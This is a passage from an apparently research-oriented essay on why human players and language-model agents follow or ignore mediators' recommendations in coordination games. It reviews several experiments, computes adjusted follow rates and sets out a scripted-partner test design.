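Some refusals may have been correct, because delegating was not an equilibrium under every mediator that the models proposed. It was an equilibrium under 80 to 89 per cent of those proposed for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Trust, and under a smaller share for the other two games. In the Public Goods game, for example, a mediator might contribute whenever at least two of the three players delegate. A player who refuses then gets 2 points by free-riding on the other two, compared with 1.5 for delegating. To prevent this, the mediator has to stop contributing as soon as one player refuses. Voting should have eliminated some of the bad rules, but it is hard to tell whether a refusal was a mistake without knowing which rule won.

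Models that refuse a good mediator probably don't do so because they dislike the outcome. They were told to maximise their own points, and in all four games full cooperation gives every player the same number of points. Even a player who would reject 1 point because their partner gets 10 would have no reason to object. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the models' written reasoning, and it almost never found inequity aversion or competitiveness.

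In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Public Goods game, a player who delegates to a well-designed mediator never does worse than by defecting, so distrust of the other players doesn't justify refusing. No mediator can offer quite the same guarantee in Trust or the Traveler's Dilemma. If a partner acts alone and names 5 in the Traveler's Dilemma, a mediator that names 2 for a lone delegator earns that player 4 points, while a player who named 4 would get 6. A player would then refuse out of hope that the partner will be generous or careless, rather than out of distrust. That hope has some basis when one possible partner is GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games even without a mediator.

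A model might also doubt that the mediator would act as the prompt described. The classification had a category for distrust of other players but none for distrust of the mediator, so it gives little evidence about whether models had this doubt.

Poor reasoning is the most likely explanation, at least for GPT-4o. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which it recognised that delegating was the dominant choice but still randomised in order to "stay unpredictable". Unpredictability helps in a game like Matching Pennies, where an opponent can profit from guessing a player's next move, but not when the player wants the partner to expect delegation. GPT-4o seems to have understood the rules but applied a strategy suited to a different kind of game. Some of its refusals may also have been chance results of randomising, even when it gave delegation a substantial probability.

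The classification found almost no misunderstanding of the rules, but that category covered only confusion that a model expressed, so a model that confidently misread the mediator's rule would not have counted. A model's written reasoning also may not show what caused its choice. The experimenters didn't ask the models what they expected their partners to do, so it isn't clear how often a refusal depended on such an expectation.

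The mediator's effect is also difficult to separate from that of the procedure for choosing it. Tewolde and colleagues held a vote because agents facing several similar mediators would otherwise have had to coordinate on which one to use. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde says that the success of mediation and contracts may depend on these procedures. He also suggests that contracts and mediators may have worked better than reputations because their effect on the game was easier for models to see.

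Tewolde and colleagues included a stag hunt for comparison, and it is the only one of their games in which the models could have failed by expecting different equilibria. The models averaged 3.67 points without a mediator and 4.71 with one, out of the 5 that each gets when both hunt the stag. A mediator can hunt hares for anyone who delegates alone, which removes the risk of hunting a stag without help. A model that had been avoiding that risk would have reason to delegate even if it had no idea what its partner would do, so the improvement doesn't show that the models had lacked only a shared expectation.

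## How to separate the causes of disobedience in people and AI agents

Players ignore mediators for different reasons, and each reason produces a different pattern in who disobeys and when. The first five rows of the table list causes of disobedience. The last row covers players who obey any advice, because their obedience can hide the first five causes.

| Cause | Pattern it predicts | Treatment that isolates it |
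|---|---|---|
| Unclear signal | Neither player's choices depend on the signal until a convention forms | Name the actions in the signal and keep the same lottery |
| Doubt about the partner | Players disobey most where a small risk of a disobedient partner makes obeying unprofitable | Supply a partner that is certain to obey |
| Rejection of an unequal outcome | The unfavoured player disobeys, even with a partner that is certain to obey | Keep the obedient partner and vary whether anyone receives its payoff |
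| Pursuit of a jointly better outcome | The favoured player disobeys by choosing the gentler action | Remove the better outcome from the game, or let the device recommend it sometimes |
| Advice that violates the obedience constraint | Players disobey more as they become surer that the partner will obey | Change the probabilities until the constraint holds and keep the wording |
| Indiscriminate compliance | Players follow good and bad advice equally often | Recommend an action that clearly costs the player points |

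With an obedient partner, players should disobey less often out of doubt and more often when the advice violates the obedience constraint, as the "very good" recommendations in Chicken do.

Causes can also combine. In G(10,1), the Battle of the Sexes that pays 10 to one player and 1 to the other, an unfavoured player may obey despite the inequality or despite a little doubt about the partner, but not despite both. Removing either cause then restores obedience, so an experimenter who tested them separately could attribute the whole failure to each. It is therefore better to vary the causes in the same experiment than to test one and attribute the remaining disobedience to another.

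### Baselines and the player who disobeys

A follow rate includes choices that players would have made without any advice. In G(10,1), Anbarcı and colleagues found that favoured players followed 87.0 per cent of the automatic recommendations, compared with 46.8 per cent for unfavoured players. Subjects without advice chose the favoured action, A, 80.3 per cent of the time and B 19.7 per cent. The recommendations therefore raised the choice of A among favoured players by about 7 percentage points and the choice of B among unfavoured players by about 27. The advice had a larger effect on the unfavoured players, even though they followed it less often.

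The favoured players also had less room to change. To allow for this, divide the increase by the largest increase possible:

**(F − N)/(1 − N)**

Here F is the follow rate and N is how often players choose the same action without a recommendation. In G(10,1) the result is 34 per cent for both kinds of player. That is what would happen if a third of choices simply followed the advice and the rest took no notice of it. (This is arithmetic from the published averages, not a result that Anbarcı and colleagues report.)

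The same calculation gives 80 per cent for favoured players and 73 per cent for unfavoured players in G(10,7), and about 66 and 65 per cent in G(13,7). The gap is much wider in the other three games, at 63 and 45 per cent in G(7,1), 82 and 52 in G(10,4), and 55 and 27 in G(13,1). In those games, something about the unfavourable recommendation made players less responsive to it. However, the measure can't detect reluctance that players would have had without advice, because a player who always refuses to choose B lowers both the baseline and the follow rate.

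Knowing which player disobeys helps narrow down the cause. An unfavoured player may resent the outcome or doubt that the partner will obey, but neither motive is likely to make a favoured player disobey in these games. If favoured players disobey often, the experimenter should look first for misunderstanding or, in a game like Chicken, an attempt to cooperate.

The baseline has to come from the same people under the same conditions. In this experiment, subjects who played the rounds without advice first were later four or five percentage points more likely to follow advice than those who started with it. Obedience also rose by about six percentage points over nine rounds. Always running the baseline first would mix these changes with the effect of the advice, so Anbarcı and colleagues ran the rounds with and without advice in both orders.

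### How much miscoordination the advice removed

Players in this Battle of the Sexes coordinate when they choose different actions. The averages that Anbarcı and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of how much the advice helped, if the two players' choices are independent once they have received any recommendations. Again, Anbarcı and colleagues do not report the calculation below.

Without advice, the probability of coordinating in G(10,1) is

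**2 · 0.803 · 0.197 = 0.316**

With advice, a pair coordinates if both players obey or both disobey:

**0.870 · 0.468 + 0.130 · 0.532 = 0.476**

The advice therefore lowered miscoordination from 68.4 to 52.4 per cent, a relative reduction of about 23 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for G(10,7) and groups the remaining failures by what the players chose. All figures are percentages.

| | G(10,1) | G(10,7) |
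|---|---|---|
| Coordinated without advice | 31.6 | 48.4 |
| Coordinated with advice | 47.6 | 78.6 |
| *Share of miscoordination removed* | *23* | *59* |
| Both chose A despite advice | 46.3 | 14.4 |
| Both chose B despite advice | 6.1 | 7.0 |

Independence is a strong assumption, because subjects in a group of four may have picked up each other's habits. Without it, the follow rates show only that coordination was between 34 and 60 per cent in G(10,1) and between 76 and 93 per cent in G(10,7).

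The choice of baseline matters here too. In the mixed equilibrium of G(10,1), players coordinate 16.5 per cent of the time, about half as often as these subjects seem to have done. With the equilibrium as the baseline, the advice would appear to have removed 37 per cent of miscoordination instead of 23. In G(10,7) the subjects played almost exactly as the equilibrium predicts, so the two baselines agree.

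The 23 per cent were not necessarily selection failures, because a fair coin can settle a real dispute as well as supply a shared expectation. Conflict over outcomes is only one of several possible causes of the remaining 77 per cent.

When both players chose B, the favoured player had disobeyed and given up a chance of the higher payoff, which neither resentment nor holding out explains. These cases make up about 12 per cent of the remaining failures in G(10,1) and a third of those in G(10,7). When both chose A, the unfavoured player had disobeyed. Conflict could explain this, but so could doubt about the partner, because favoured partners disobeyed often enough to make disobeying the better choice even for an entirely selfish player. Some unfavoured players might have gladly accepted the 1 point if they had been surer of getting it. Conflict could therefore explain at most 46 of the 52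 percentage points of remaining miscoordination in G(10,1), and doubt could explain the same 46.

### Language models without a mediator

The first difficulty with language models is a lack of experiments. A short search of preprints up to October 2026 found no experiment that gave models from 2025 or 2026 a correlated signal or a third party's advice and measured whether they followed it. The search did not cover news or company publications, so such a test may exist. Tewolde and colleagues told models in their prompts that the mediator "will play an action for you", so they tested delegation rather than advice.

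Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, come closest. They collected 201,600 one-shot decisions from six versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 series in two-by-two games that other researchers had already run with people. They then fitted a model of play that relaxes the obedience constraint:

**Σₛ p(r, s) · [u(d, s) − u(r, s)] ≤ γ**

The sum is what a player gains by taking action d whenever the recommendation is r, averaged over all the mediator's draws. In a correlated equilibrium the gain can't be positive, so γ is zero. A larger γ allows some profitable disobedience, and a large enough γ allows any distribution. Many distributions may satisfy the relaxed constraints, so Zhao and colleagues pick the one that spreads probability most evenly.

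This model fitted play between AIs better overall than a standard model in which imperfect players choose independently. The standard model did better for human-AI games that Zhao and colleagues constructed by treating the two sides as independent. Neither result shows that a language model would obey a mediator, because the recommendations exist only in the mathematics. The better fit for play between AIs is also not very surprising, because the preferred version has four adjustable values of γ to explain the three independent outcome frequencies in a two-by-two game.

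Studies without a mediator give a rough baseline. Sun and Li (2025) report in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* that Akata and colleagues had GPT-4, a model from 2023, play a repeated Battle of the Sexes and found that it rarely discovered turn-taking. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) quotes the same work as finding that models "behave suboptimally in games that require coordination". By contrast, most of the Hong Kong students with fixed partners found turn-taking without a signal.

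Later results are more mixed. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), every tested model coordinated more as a repeated Battle of the Sexes went on, but coordination dropped sharply when the prompt gave the agents selfish personalities. This is a little odd, since a player who cares only about points gets nothing by failing to match the partner's choice. The models may have taken "selfish" as an instruction to insist on their favourite option, in which case the prompt created the conflict.

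Letting agents exchange messages does not necessarily make coordination easier. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that GPT-4o agents went from almost complete failure to moderate coordination over repeated rounds without communication. When they could exchange messages, coordination improved only slightly and stayed lower overall. The comparison is tentative because the experimenters ran this game fewer times than their others.

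### Copies that reason alike

Two AI agents may be copies of the same model, a situation with few parallels among people. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that its partner was running the same model and had the two play one round of each game without communicating. They scored each game from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, and 0 for the symmetric equilibrium with the lowest payoff.

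Copies tended to do well when they needed to match and badly when they needed to differ. Several open-weight models, whose parameters are public, scored below −0.5 in a game that rewarded different choices, although some of them did well in games that rewarded the same choice. Results in the Battle of the Sexes were mixed, and a few models had strongly negative scores. The two models the experimenters accessed through a company's service did better. Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the Battle of the Sexes and two other games. Sinishaw and colleagues caution that these two models were also run differently from the rest, so ability may not explain the whole gap.

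Two copies of a model often fail to choose different actions. If each independently chooses A with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half. If the model always gives the same answer, they never differ. More reasoning doesn't help if both copies reach the same conclusion, so they need something that distinguishes them, such as a message that names one of them player 1 or a mediator that sends them different recommendations.

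Better results with such a mediator would be good evidence of a selection failure only if the copies had been failing without it. Gemini 3.5 Flash already coordinates so well in many games that advice could hardly improve the result, and a follow rate near 100 per cent in those games would show little.

Copies also complicate the obedience constraint, which assumes that the partner keeps obeying when a player disobeys. A model may reason that its copy will make the same decision. In Duffy and Feltovich's "very good" treatment, a player who hears "cooperate" expects 6.56 points from obeying and 8 from defecting if the partner obeys. Suppose the player believes that if it defects, a copy that also hears "cooperate" will defect with probability b. Both get nothing if they both defect, so the expected payoff from defecting falls to 8(1 − b). Obeying is better once b is above about 0.18. A copy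 could therefore follow advice that isn't an equilibrium even if it doesn't obey indiscriminately.

Some models seem to reason this way. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models playing a Prisoner's Dilemma a score for how similar their partner was to them. Six always defected at a score of 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker. Philosophers disagree about which response is rational, because a player's choice can be evidence of what a copy will do without causing it.

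The models' choices depended less on where the score came from. Even when told that the score measured agreement between random die rolls or coin tosses, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more as it rose. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised the scores as noise, but still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 per cent. A mediator's message might likewise change a model's choice without giving it any useful information about its partner.

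### Advice that looks like an instruction

Companies train language models to follow instructions, and a model receives both instructions and recommendations as text in its prompt. A model may follow the recommendation "play B" because it has checked that B is in its interest, or because it treats the recommendation as part of its task.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows how much a prompt's wording can matter. Gemini agents bid against each other for a shared resource. When prompted to maximize their payoff in the current round only, they converged to the Nash equilibrium. They moved close to the best joint outcome when the prompt instead contained a ten-round goal, an explanation that everyone would gain by lowering their bids, and advice to match low bids and punish high ones.

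Yao and colleagues call this cooperation and find that fairness is central to the agents' written reasoning. But the second prompt described the cooperative strategy in detail, so the agents may have been following a plan they would not have found or preferred on their own. A mediator experiment would have the same problem if its prompt praised the recommendations or explained why a good player follows them.

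Messages can also make a model's behaviour more stable, whether or not it understands them. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small models played four kinds of repeated game. Without communication, the models changed their action between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time. When each could first send the other a non-binding sentence, the rate fell to 18.9 per cent and average payoffs rose. The effect was much larger in two of the four models than in the other two, and in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, the messages made behaviour significantly less stable.

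Lorè and colleagues tested how the messages affected decisions by replaying those decisions with altered prompts. In some prompts they replaced the partner's message with irrelevant text, and in others they attributed it to the wrong player. A test of a mediator needs a similar control, because a recommendation might change a model's choices simply by mentioning an action.

### Randomising, labels and garbled messages

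A player in a mixed equilibrium has to be unpredictable, which is hard for language models. Sun and Li note that models working only from a prompt have trouble reaching stable outcomes when an equilibrium requires randomising. Without messages, two of the models Lorè and colleagues tested, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, switched actions more than 90 per cent of the time. A player who draws each action independently with fixed probabilities would switch at most 50 per cent of the time on average.

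In Snowdrift, another version of Chicken, both Qwen agents switched between cooperating and defecting every round in 583 of 600 pairs. In 88 per cent of those pairs they switched in step, both cooperating in one round and both defecting in the next. They were not taking turns, although one player's record alone would look the same. Each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and nothing for mutual defection, and when only one defected, the defector received 5 and the other 1. Switching in step therefore earned each player an average of 1.5 points a round, while taking turns to defect would have earned 3. These are small models, and the strongest ones may behave differently.

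A mediator can supply the randomness that such agents lack. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes it as a random seed that two AI policies share before they act. In the paper's Chicken example, the best correlated equilibrium gives the pair a total of 10.5 points, compared with 9.33 without the seed. Software can share a seed easily, but the result is theoretical and assumes that the agents respond correctly to the seed.

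A follow rate can also be misleading if the mediator alternates its recommendations to keep them balanced. An agent that ignores the mediator but alternates its own actions in step will appear perfectly obedient, or perfectly disobedient if it is one round out of step. Drawing each recommendation at random avoids this.

Action labels cause a similar problem. A model that tends to pick the first option on a list will seem to obey whenever the mediator recommends that option. Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the labels for this reason. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses a related check, a second Battle of the Sexes with the payoffs swapped so that each option favours the other player. If the model's choice follows the label instead of the payoff, that choice doesn't express a preference about the outcome.

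Coordination may also fail because the recommendation or the action is changed in transit. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), groups of models played a stag hunt in which a program reversed some agents' choices. The other agents read the reversed choices, which also determined the result. When the program reversed four agents' choices in groups of five that needed three stag hunters, 12 per cent of hunts succeeded, whereas the agents' original choices would have succeeded 78 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only the results would think that the agents had stopped cooperating. Honest agents did choose the stag less often as the corruption increased, but the program's reversals caused most of the drop in success. When a mediator is used, the log should therefore record separately the recommendation sent, the text the agent received, the action it chose and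 the action that took effect.

### A test with a scripted partner

An experimenter could test most of these causes with one-shot games and a simple program as the partner. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) has already paired language models with scripted partners in a game about a shared risk. The main game would be the Battle of the Sexes with the G(10,1) and G(10,7) payoffs, so that the experimenter could compare the results with those from Istanbul.

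| Partner | Who gets the partner's points | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | Its user | None |
| Another model | Its user | A separate coin toss for each player |
| Another model | Its user | One coin toss, with opposite recommendations |
| Script that always obeys | Another user | One coin toss, with opposite recommendations |
| Script that always obeys | Nobody | One coin toss, with opposite recommendations |
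| Script that always obeys | Nobody | B for both players |

The prompt would tell the model to earn as many points as it can for its user. It would also explain how the mediator draws its recommendations, say that the model may ignore them, and state whether the partner is a script.

As a placebo, the experimenter can toss a separate coin for each player's recommendation, so that it carries no information about what the partner heard. If these recommendations change the model's choices as much as those from a shared coin do, the model is responding to the wording rather than the correlation. When the partner is another model, the experimenter should test both copies and different models, because a model paired with its own copy may reason about itself.

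The scripts separate doubt about the partner from dislike of an unequal result in the same way as Cason and Sharma's robots. Resentment of a partner's conduct can look like doubt, so an extra treatment might check for it with a script that disobeys one recommendation in ten at random. In G(10,1), that rate is just high enough to make disobeying profitable for a selfish unfavoured player.

In the last row, the script will choose B as recommended. The model gets 10 points by choosing A and nothing by following the advice, and there is no other player to be kind to. A model that still chooses B is either complying indiscriminately or misreading the game. The experimenter can tell these apart by asking the model, in separate runs, how many points each action would earn.

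In Chicken, if a model favoured by the fair coin cooperates only when another user receives the partner's points, it is probably aiming for the jointly better outcome. The York payoffs, which give the pair the same total either way, would show whether it is seeking equality or a larger total.

The other check is the "very good" device from Chicken, played against a script whose points go to nobody. To maximize its points, a model should defect whichever move the device recommends. If it follows recommendations to cooperate, it loses about 1.4 points each time. This loss is much less obvious than the one in the Battle of the Sexes, because the model has to work out the odds. A model that refuses "B for both" but follows the advice to cooperate here may be making a mistake in probability or deferring when little is at stake.

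Each condition needs enough runs to estimate the follow rate precisely. With ten runs, the number Kundu and colleagues used for each decision, a follow rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. With 200 runs, the standard error is about 3.5 points. The experimenter could divide the 200 runs equally among four arrangements of the labels and the order of the options. Testing every recommendation in the table for both payoff versions would take 4,000 decisions, and the Chicken treatments with their own baseline would take another 1,400. Sinishaw and colleagues ran about 53,000 tests across 13 models, so 5,400 decisions for each model is feasible. Rewording the instructions would also be worthwhile, because repeating one prompt measures the response to that prompt precisely but provides little evidence about responses to other prompts.

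Models that can't randomise well could state a probability for each action and let a computer draw the action. To test whether an unclear signal causes disobedience, the experimenter could replace A and B in the mediator's message with symbols such as @ and #, without changing the game.

### What each result would mean for a mediator

If models follow plain recommendations but not symbols, or obey only when the recommended action is listed first, the mediator needs a better signal. A fixed message format that names the player and the action would be a good start. Changing the payoffs or adding penalties would be wasted effort, because the models haven't understood what the mediator is proposing.

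Models that obey when paired with a scripted partner but disobey when paired with each other need assurance about their partners. The mediator could publish how often agents in each role have followed its recommendations, so that the others can judge whether following is worthwhile. It could also choose a device that keeps following worthwhile even if partners disobey more often, though payoffs may be slightly lower when everyone obeys. Assurance will last only if it is true, because if partners disobey one time in five, a more accurate record of their behaviour will give the agents that still obey more reason to stop.

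If unfavoured models instead refuse even when the partner is certain to obey, but accept once nobody gets the partner's points, more reassurance won't help. The mediator needs different terms, such as a smaller gap between the players' points or a payment from the favoured player. Before changing the terms, it should find out whether the objection comes from the user or the agent. The user may have told the agent not to accept a bad deal, or the agent may have learned a habit of splitting things equally that its user doesn't share. In the second case, correcting the agent would be better than changing the terms for everyone.

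Favoured models that disobey in order to cooperate also need different terms, though for the opposite reason. The mediator can recommend the cooperative outcome as often as the obedience constraints allow. To reach it every time, the players would need enforcement through a contract or a mediator that acts for them. The same is true of any advice that agents refuse because refusing does give them a higher payoff. Better wording might raise obedience for a while, but only among agents that haven't worked out the payoffs.

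Models that choose B when it earns them nothing would follow a mediator's advice close to 100 per cent of the time, whether the advice was good, mistaken or designed to benefit someone else. This would make the mediator look very successful, so operators would have to check the obedience constraints and each user's payoff directly. They would also have to make sure that an impostor can't send recommendations in the mediator's name.
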